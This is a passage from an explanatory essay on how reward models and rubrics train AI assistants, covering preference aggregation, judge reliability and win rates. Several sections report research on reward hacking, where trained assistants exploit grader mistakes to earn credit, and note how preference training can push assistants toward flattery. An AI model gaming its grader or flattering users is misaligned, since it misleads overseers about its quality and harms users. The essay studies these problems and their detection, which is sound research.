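| 1.7 billion parameters | Comparisons | 66.8% | 3.042 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Ratings | 68.1% | 3.222 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Comparisons | 63.2% | 2.989 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Ratings | 69.1% | 3.195 |

At the larger size, comparison-trained and rating-trained models were about equally good at ordering answers to the same prompt, and the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But the answers the comparison-trained models kept were rated 0.18 points lower on average. Picking at random would have given an average rating of 2.83, and sorting by the annotators' own ratings would have given 3.73. The rating-trained models achieved about 44% of the possible gain over random selection, and the comparison-trained models about 24%. At the smaller size, the comparison-trained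 models were also clearly worse at ordering answers to the same prompt, so their poorer selection is less surprising.

Ratings contain information about which prompts got better answers overall, and comparisons don't, but this seems to explain only part of the 0.18-point gap. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained larger models on the difference between the two ratings in each pair, which hides the pair's average. These models had no more information about the averages than the comparison-trained ones, yet the answers they kept averaged 3.162. The missing averages therefore account for about a third of the gap, and the experiment doesn't identify what accounts for the rest.

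They tested the averages more directly on a larger set of prompts with four rated answers each. Models trained without the averages were slightly better at ordering answers within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3% at the larger size), but the answers they kept were rated 0.12 points lower. A team that chose its reward model by accuracy within prompts would therefore have picked the worse one for deciding which answers to keep.

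Scores from published reward models are partly comparable across prompts, even though training on comparisons doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six such models, three of them trained on comparisons, and subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Presumably, because the same network scores answers to every prompt, it learns some general signs of a good answer.

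A company that shows customers only answers above a certain score can't assume that its cut-off will mean the same thing when customers start asking about something else. When the researchers set a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts, the same cut-off kept between 46% and 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of the increase may reflect a real difference in quality, as the two datasets used different sources of answers.

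### A circle of preferences

Suppose the assistant has three possible replies for the soup seller: the candid one, the praise, and a question about what she knows about her costs. A third of the annotators care most about accuracy and rank the replies, from best to worst, as candid, question, praise. Another third care most about her feelings and rank them question, praise, candid. The remaining third care most about doing what she asked and rank them praise, candid, question.

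Each person's ranking makes sense, but across the group, two thirds prefer the candid reply to the question, two thirds prefer the question to the praise, and two thirds prefer the praise to the candid reply. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because the candid reply would have to score higher than the question, the question higher than the praise, and the praise higher than the candid reply.

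*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for scores to match preferences exactly, which is that the log odds of the preferences must add up to zero around every circle. Here, each of the three preferences has odds of two to one, which have a logarithm of 0.69, so the sum is 2.08. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split each time. Someone looking only at those scores would conclude that the annotators had no preference, even though every one of them did.

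Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, distort the ranking instead of flattening it when they are less symmetrical. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes this problem as most severe when the data record only wins and losses, which is how most teams store preferences.

Pairwise comparisons can't reveal the three groups, because the data would look the same if every annotator chose the majority's answer to each pair two times out of three. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers need rankings of at least three answers to identify hidden types of annotator. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, but the standard loss splits them into pairs.

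### A majority and a minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's training data. One of its examples is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

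Suppose 80 of 100 users are from richer families and each loses one point of benefit by reading about the grant, while each of the 20 poorer users gains 50 points. Mentioning the grant produces a net benefit of 920 points. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the answer without the grant scores 1.4 higher. The gap would be the same if the grant were worth 5,000 points to each poorer user, because each user's choice counts once, however much they gain or lose.

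Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the learned scores rank answers by their average chance of beating another answer. This voting rule, called the Borda count, can rank one answer above another that most people prefer. If 60 people prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score. Without C in the comparisons, A would score higher than B.

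Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the scores usually rank answers by average benefit if disagreement is like random noise that affects all answers in the same way. This may describe annotators who occasionally misread an answer, but it doesn't describe the students, whose circumstances affect one answer much more than the other. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't recommend giving strong preferences unlimited weight, since a small group with extreme views could then decide what everybody gets.

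Researchers tested one remedy on Anthropic's public data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary preference model trained on this mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of the range. This penalises answers that people with different aims would disagree about. The best version reduced the figure to 13.4%, with accuracy on helpfulness only falling to 66.2%, from 68.2% for the ordinary model.

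### What training recovers when the model is wrong

Real judgements probably never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it matters what training produces when they don't. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start with the cases where the model does fit. Some set of scores will reproduce the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, every comparison pairs an answer drawn from a pool of winners with one drawn independently from a pool of losers. A team breaks this condition if it makes each winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two then depend on each other.

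Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit, the target of training is the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's real preferences. They measure closeness by KL divergence, averaged over pairs of answers in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. A team's choice of which pairs to show people can therefore change the ranking. In the circle of soup replies, suppose annotators compared the candid reply with the question ten times as often as they compared any other pair. The three scores would no longer be equal. The candid reply would come top, the praise second and the question last, and the model would predict that 57% of people prefer the candid reply to the praise, when only a third do.

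More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem when preferences don't fit the model. In an experiment with artificial preferences, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. The average error in the model's predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't. The scores approached the same values in both cases, so a team that checked only whether its scores had stabilised would have missed the problem.

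### Predicting choices the model has not seen

Teams usually check a preference model by measuring its held-out accuracy. They set some comparisons aside before training, then count how often the trained model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Disagreement between annotators caps a reward model's accuracy at predicting their choices. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other, a model that always backs the majority will match a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time, and no model can do better. The cap is hard to work out from agreement figures alone. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers had divided them to the same degree, the cap would be about 84%. If they had been unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be 72.6%.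 The 72.4% accuracy of OpenAI's reward models could therefore be close to the cap or well below it.

Removing the comparisons on which people disagree raises both agreement and accuracy without improving the model. Accuracy also depends on the choice of test. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on comparisons from one of those datasets. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the model trained on Anthropic's data to 82.2% for the one trained on data from the same source as the test. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for that test, so these figures measure how often two models agree.

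A model can predict annotators' choices accurately and still give a poor measure of helpfulness, because it also learns the mistakes that annotators share. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who rely partly on judgement and partly on habits, such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose careful judgement alone would put the candid reply ahead by 0.5, but a habit of favouring tidy lists shifts the scores by 1.5 towards the praise. The praise then leads by 1 and wins 73% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model can fit those choices perfectly and include the effect of the habit in the score. Without further assumptions, comparisons alone can't separate the habit from the judgement.

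Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a preference model only on choices about helpfulness. It predicted new choices correctly 72.6% of the time, about as well as OpenAI's model, but scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts. The model had learned to favour the answers those annotators found more helpful, and a harmful answer often does more of what the user asked than a refusal does. Its accuracy didn't show that it would be a poor judge for a company that also wants its assistant to be safe.

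### Whether a rough ranking is enough

A defender of the single score could accept most of this and reply that teams usually need only a rough ranking to choose which of several answers to send, not an exact measure of how helpful each one is. Lambert similarly calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation that often works well.

This defence holds up fairly well for best-of-N. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so adding the same arbitrary amount to all their scores can't change the winner. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had their larger models pick the best of four answers, the choices of rating-trained and comparison-trained models differed by only 0.016 rating points, which may be chance. But retraining the same model from a different random starting point reversed the order of 15% to 19% of pairs, so many customers would get a different answer even though the average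 quality may hardly change.

A rough order doesn't help if the order is wrong. The answer that leaves out the Pell Grant ranks first, so a poorer student who gets that answer won't learn about the grant. The defence that a rough order is enough works best when people broadly want the same thing and their judgements differ mainly because of carelessness.

When two versions of an assistant answer the same prompts, adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the difference between the versions' averages. But that difference depends on how far apart the scores are, not only on which answer scores higher. For example, a new version that gains 3 points on one prompt and loses 1 point on each of two others has a higher average, although people would prefer the old version's answers on two of the three prompts. The comparison is weaker still if the versions answer different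 prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that all the published reward models they tested gave lower average scores to answers to longer prompts, while human ratings showed no clear difference. If a company's customers began to write longer prompts, its average score could therefore fall even if its answers were no worse.

Reinforcement learning depends most directly on the size of the gaps. Zhao proves that, in an idealised version of training with a KL penalty, the assistant multiplies its original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every answer's score has no effect after rescaling, so only the gaps matter. With β at 0.5, the gap for the spelling mistake would multiply the odds of the correct spelling by 361, while the gap for the medicine would multiply the odds of the warning by only 2.25. Training would therefore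 push the assistant much harder towards correct spelling than towards warning people about the interaction.

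## Breaking helpfulness into written criteria

A comparison records that an annotator picked the candid reply to the soup seller over the praise, but not whether they chose it for its accuracy, brevity or tone. Many teams now ask narrower questions instead, such as whether the reply mentions the lost pound, and combine the answers into a score. A team that cared about the drug interaction could make the warning a separate criterion with a large weight, even if four annotators in ten would have chosen the reply without it.

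### Separate scores for separate attributes

A team can train a model on NVIDIA's five ratings, which include helpfulness and verbosity, so that it outputs five numbers instead of one. The model is built much like an ordinary reward model, except that its last layer has five sets of weights and training reduces the difference between each prediction and the annotators' rating. A response that gives clear but inaccurate praise might get a 4 for coherence and a 1 for correctness.

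Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so somebody has to decide how much each attribute counts. Verbosity is hard to weight because a long answer suits a student who wants the background but annoys someone who wants a yes or no. ArmoRM, a reward model released in 2024, uses a second, smaller network to set the weights for each prompt. But that network is trained on ordinary comparisons of whole answers, so overall judgements still determine how the attributes are combined.

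A model can also use measurements that no annotator has to make. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four of them: an answer's length, a toxicity score, a sign of whether it was a refusal, and its closeness in meaning to the prompt. The score becomes

r = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f)

Here h is the language model's numerical summary of the text, f holds the four measurements, and w, φ and ψ are learned weights. The last term lets the effect of a measurement depend on the text, so a refusal can lower the score when the request is for a recipe and raise it when the request is about explosives.

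They tried this with ten language models on Anthropic's public comparisons, using ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separate preferred answers from rejected ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Every model scored below 0.74 without the measurements, and the best reached 0.84 with them. This is a large gain in predicting annotators' choices, but a model given an answer's length can also more closely copy any tendency annotators have to favour long answers.

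### Rubrics for individual prompts

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, often with a weight for each. Many are written for a single prompt. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and decides which criteria the answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned those decisions into a reward with a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

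Each c is 1 if the answer meets its criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1.

Here is a rubric for the soup seller's request, applied to the candid reply and the praise.

| Criterion | Candid reply | Praise | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the plan's main strengths | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Explains why customers would like each one | No | Yes | 1 | 4 |
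| States that every bowl loses £1 | Yes | No | 5 | 2 |
| Suggests a way to stop the loss | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| Keeps an encouraging tone throughout | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |

Under weights A, the candid reply scores 10 of 12 points (0.83) and the praise scores 4 (0.33). Under weights B, the candid reply scores 6 (0.50) and the praise scores 9 (0.75). The yes-or-no decisions are the same under both sets of weights. Weights A would suit a team that worries most about her savings, and weights B would suit a team that puts her request first.

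Splitting a concern into more criteria gives it more weight, even in a rubric that weights every criterion equally. Equal weights produce a tie at 0.6 here, but if the rubric's writer had put the loss and its remedy into one criterion, the candid reply would have met two of the four criteria and the praise three.

Many AI judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked their judges for a yes or no on each criterion, along with an explanation. When the explanation comes first, the verdict depends partly on it. For example, a judge can subtract a £7 cost from £6 of revenue before deciding whether a plan loses money. A judge can also reason this way without a rubric and then mark the whole answer out of 10. In both cases a person can read the explanation, but it may not be the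 real cause of the verdict.

### What training on criteria has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using a reference answer for each. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini judging its answers against the rubrics. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores out of 10 from a judge that saw no rubric.

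In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A second experiment, on HealthBench's own prompts, helps show where the gain came from. Training on plain marks out of 10 produced a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and to 35.9% with rubrics written from reference answers. About two thirds of the improvement therefore appeared once the judge had a reference answer, without any written criteria. Training on rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer produced a score of 32.0%, hardly better than using a reference answer and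 no rubric. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may have learned to write answers which that particular judge favors. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because that test has right answers.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) covers everyday requests. The researchers generated answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 instructions. They had a large language model list the ways an answer could fail and rate the importance of each from 0 to 100. A judge scored every answer on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For items that software can check, such as whether a text contains three commas, they also used a small program. They then trained the assistant on pairs of answers, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred.

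Of the methods tried, only this one improved the assistant on all five tests. On InFoBench, which counts how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, raised the InFoBench score to 82.0 but lowered scores on two other tests of following detailed instructions.

The paper's title is broader than these results, though. Three of the five tests measure whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which are what a checklist contains. On the two tests of general conversation, Skywork did better, narrowly on one (55.1 against 54.6) and clearly on the other (44.8 against 36.2). It was also much better at predicting which of two answers people had labelled as better. A company whose customers send long lists of requirements has more reason to switch to checklists than one whose customers mostly want to talk something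 through.

Written criteria can also supplement rewards based on automated checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in maths solutions that reach the right answer.

### Whether criteria are easier to judge

The argument for preferring rubrics has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge can decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion more reliably than how good the whole answer is.
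2. The weighted sum of the criteria equals the quality of the answer.
3. So a rubric score is a more valid measure of quality than one overall judgement.

There is decent evidence that language models judge answers more accurately when they are given written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues took HealthBench answers that practitioners had approved, made a worse copy of each, and asked judges of several sizes to score both. With a rubric, every judge scored the better answer higher more often, and small judges improved most. The rubric helps a weak judge because it supplies facts that the judge would otherwise have to know.

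HealthBench is the largest test of whether people find criteria easy to judge. OpenAI published it in May 2025, with 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria from 262 physicians. To check its grading model, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met criteria from a set of 34 that applied to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, both between 55% and 75% of the time. GPT-4.1's macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria, was 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

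Physicians who graded the same criterion on the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every case had two graders, that would be a κ of about 0.36. InstructGPT's annotators compared whole answers and agreed 72.6% of the time, which is a κ of 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because medicine is harder than most of what those annotators read, but they suggest that a written criterion doesn't guarantee agreement.

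Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of the disagreement in 60,896 of these judgements. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, the choice of criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the other 81.8%. Medical specialty and the wording of the criterion explained little of the disagreement. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference. They also classed about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that a grader has to judge what is appropriate instead of checking a fact, so rubrics still involve much of the vague judgement they were supposed to remove.

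Later comparisons of AI judges with physicians have had mixed results. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports macro F1 scores of 0.844 and 0.808 for its judge against two groups of physicians, over 82,500 decisions per group. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against HealthBench's physicians on 52 English cases, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. A judge that matches physicians on average may still make different mistakes from theirs, and training an assistant on the judge's scores rewards it for exploiting those mistakes.

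Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a judge gives credit that other models reject. They trained the same small model on rubrics twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers against the same rubrics. In medicine, all three rejected 39% of the credit the small model had newly earned early in the GPT-4o-mini run, and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so a better judge might have confirmed less of their gain.

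Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic as the required claim. For example, such a judge might decide that "keep an eye on your costs" tells the soup seller that they lose a pound on every bowl.

### What the sum leaves out

Suppose a third reply to the soup seller meets all five criteria and adds that she can claim a £20,000 government grant, which doesn't exist. The reply scores 1 under either set of weights, because no criterion mentions grants.

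Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether rubrics detect errors in medical answers. They had a language model insert a single error into an otherwise unchanged answer, choosing from 13 types such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, and graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change a diagnosis or a patient's treatment. The most common result was the same score for both versions. On HealthBench, the chance that the original outscored the altered version, counting a tie as half, was 0.599, where 0.5 would mean the rubric could not tell them apart. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although clinicians agreed that they mattered. A grader that misses an inserted error would probably also miss a similar one made by an assistant, though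 the inserted errors may differ from those assistants make on their own.

HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 questions from clinicians, did even worse, performing close to chance. It averaged about two criteria per question in this study, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench.

Omissions from a rubric matter more when it is used for training, because the assistant can score higher by doing more of what the rubric lists and neglecting everything else. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the stronger judge, judges given the rubrics preferred the trained assistant's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the answer from before training on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

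This is probably because 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded. The split was less extreme in HealthBench, at 76.1% and 22.5%. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional reports a score adjusted for length, which removes some of the reward for covering everything.

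A defender of rubrics could object that the second group of judges gave overall impressions, which rubrics are meant to improve on, and may have disliked long answers. A dislike of long answers would explain the drop in conciseness, but it fits less well with the drop in factual correctness or with a separate count in which incorrect claims increased during training, though language models produced both of those measurements too.

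Researchers who train on criteria often bring an overall judgement back in. Early in the checklist project, the assistant sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response should address the request directly and suit its context. This criterion is close to an overall judgement of the answer. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall when they showed the judge the rubric and asked for a single mark out of 10, instead of adding up marks for each criterion. The criteria were most useful as guidance for an overall judgement, which counts against the second premise.

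Weights may matter less in training than the soup example suggests. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 38.8% on HealthBench when trained without weights and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the range of criteria seems to matter more than their exact weights. But these scores are averages over 1,000 prompts. On many prompts, one answer will be better on nearly every criterion, and any sensible weights will rank it first. Weights decide the result when two answers are good in different ways, as in the soup example.

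Another option is to set the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness when the assistant is used. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, then subtracted the second copy's parameters from the first's. They did the same for harmlessness. They then multiplied each difference by a chosen number and added both to the original model, which changes its behaviour in seconds without retraining. With both numbers set to 1, their method gave an 8-billion-parameter model the highest helpfulness score of the five methods they compared (2.00, with the next at 1.81), but two other methods scored higher on harmlessness (3.25 for theirs, with the best at 5.57). Someone still has to choose the numbers, but organisations with different needs, such as a hospital and a games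 company, can choose different ones.

### Criteria that people can dispute

The best reply to these objections is that people can see a rubric's faults, because its criteria and points are written down. If two managers disagree about the soup seller, they can argue over whether the lost pound deserves 5 points or 2. With Bradley–Terry scores, they would see a gap of 1 but not how much the lost pound contributed to it.

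One of the sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published is for a question about boric acid that asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The language model that wrote the rubric copied the mistake and assigned 4 points to explaining how immulcifiers work, so an answer that questioned the word could lose marks. Anyone who reads the rubric can spot and fix this. The same mistake would be harder to find in a preference model because it would be spread across billions of parameters.

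Someone still has to read the criteria, however, and the medical half of that collection alone contains about 155,000, all written by a language model. Repairing criteria also has side effects. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion about fabricated evidence, graders detected 90.6% of the planted cases but also flagged real studies, especially recent ones that the grader had never seen. Checking claims by web search exposed more than three quarters of a sample of errors that the rubrics had missed. The same check also flagged something in 55.3% of the unaltered answers, and nobody verified how many of those flags were correct.

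Reading a rubric before training won't show how an assistant will exploit it, so researchers have begun to monitor training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the assistant's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The warning sign is a growing gap between their scores, since a judge that is always slightly generous shifts its scores by a constant amount. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge so they could identify when the assistant began to exploit each one and test an automatic detector on the training logs. A company doesn't know a real judge's biases in advance, so it has to rely on a second judge that may share them.

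## What the approach is said to improve

The fourth claim is that raising a preference model's score makes real people prefer the product. Developers say preference models bring four gains: people choose the trained assistant more often, it does better on tasks, its answers cost less to judge, and the team can revise it faster. The evidence for each gain comes from different comparisons and judges, which are often not human.

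### Higher win rates

The best-known win rate is InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators compare outputs from its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, to those from a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the annotators preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had never been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers added worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompts, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%.

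Neither figure isolates the effect of the preference model, because InstructGPT was also trained on answers that annotators wrote. The researchers trained another version on those answers alone, and InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. Most of that advantage must come from the preference model and the training that used it.

Annotators preferred the outputs of even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT against the reward model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, so satisfying these annotators took much less computing through preference training than through building a bigger model.

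Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid professional writers to write the assistant's side of conversations, then asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' replies with the assistant's own. The crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies about 57% of the time. The researchers warned against reading much into this result, because the conversations weren't necessarily representative of real tasks and nobody was trying to make the assistant fail.

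More recent win rates often come from language models acting as judges, as do the scores below. Wang and colleagues built reward models from the HelpSteer3-Preference data and used them to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. With the reward model that worked best for training, Llama's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. It also rose from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT Bench and from 52.5 to 60.0 on WildBench. The trained model scored well above GPT-4o's 79.3 on Arena Hard, but GPT-4o remained clearly better on WildBench's data analysis questions.

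### Better performance on tasks

Preference training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some tasks with known answers, including two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The resulting model passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. Annotators liked this version about as much as the one without the extra text, so their preferences showed little of the loss.

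In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of preference training depended on model size. Their small models got worse at standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the two largest improved on all but one of the tests when the prompt included no worked examples. The same pattern appeared in programming. The researchers took models already trained on Python code, trained them on preferences about ordinary conversation, and tested them on HumanEval, which runs each program to see whether it works. The larger models wrote more working programs after preference training, although the preference data contained almost no code.

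Preferences about code can be a poor guide to whether it works. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model only on comparisons of code, and it did badly on the coding questions in two tests of reward models. They suggest this is because the tests counted only correctness, while their annotators also considered comments and coding style, which a software company might reasonably want too.

According to Wang and colleagues, laboratories that use automatic checks to train models on maths, logic and competitive programming also stress the need for human feedback on other tasks, such as writing an engaging story. The researchers observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. This shows that expert judgement was still worth paying for, but the specialists may have been writing rubrics or model answers as well as comparing replies.

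### Better preference models and better assistants

If preference models cause these gains, a more accurate one should produce a better assistant. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested this in *RewardBench 2* (2025). Most of the 1,865 questions in their benchmark come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The right answer might be the only one that obeys an instruction to avoid the letter "u". The best reward model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on instructions like that. Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* tested machine judges on it.

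Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers that the same small assistant gave to each question. The questions came from seven existing tests, mostly in areas such as maths, programming and factual knowledge. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of its picks, so the score is a good guide for a team that wants to use this method, called best-of-N.

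Accuracy was much less useful for predicting how well reinforcement learning would work. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same assistant, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar assistants, with averages of around 60. A simpler method that trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, reached 60.3 from the same kind of data. The best assistant scored higher than that, but for most of the others the preference data seem to have mattered more than the preference model.

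Some accurate reward models hardly helped. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the assistant or trained on a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to copy the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), an earlier paper that proposed a rival benchmark, found that among the leading reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse assistants.

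Wang and colleagues' results include a similar reversal. In this table, RM-Bench and JudgeBench test the reward model, and Arena Hard tests the assistant trained with it.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Trained on English and code | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Trained on other languages | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
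| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three trained assistants, possibly because of answer length. RM-Bench includes cases where the wrong answer is longer than the right one. The English model scored a short right answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on other languages, the drop was only from 84.7% to 78.3%. If Arena Hard's judge also favors long answers, a reward model with the same bias would have an advantage, but the scores alone can't show whether this happened.

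### Cheaper judging and faster revision

A preference model's clearest advantage over other machine judges is that it needs less computing. Scoring an answer takes it about as much computing as a language model uses to produce one token, while a judge that writes out its reasoning may produce hundreds. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold for models of similar size. Their best reasoning judge was only slightly more accurate, scoring 84.2% on RM-Bench against the preference model's 82.4%. Averaging 32 of its judgements raised its score to 85.5% but took 32 times as much computing. The extra accuracy may justify the computing in a small evaluation, but that much computing would be hard to provide in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer the assistant generates.

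Bai and colleagues' weekly retraining is the main early evidence for faster revision. To test whether fresh judgements helped, they trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from comparisons of early models' answers. For the other, two thirds of the comparisons involved better answers, chosen by earlier preference models or written by assistants already trained on preferences. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

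This is good evidence that fresh comparisons are worth collecting, but not that a preference model makes a team faster. Crowdworkers' choices also became harder to predict as the assistant improved. The final preference model predicted them correctly 74% of the time for the early models' answers, but only 67% for the latest ones.

### Why a high win rate is partly circular

If most annotators prefer the reply that praises the soup seller to the candid one, the preference model will score praise higher, and training will make the assistant praise people more. When the team then asks similar annotators to compare the new assistant with the old one, the annotators will choose the new one because it gives more of the praise they like. The win rate will rise even if the businesses the assistant praised fail.

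A system trained on preferences and tested on similar ones should do well if the training worked at all, but training can fail, so its win rate is still worth measuring. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of their assistants didn't match the preference model's predictions, largely because the assistants' answers had moved away from the kind of text the model was trained on. A win rate would have shown this problem, while the rising preference model score did not. Win rates therefore test the fourth claim, at least for people who resemble the annotators.

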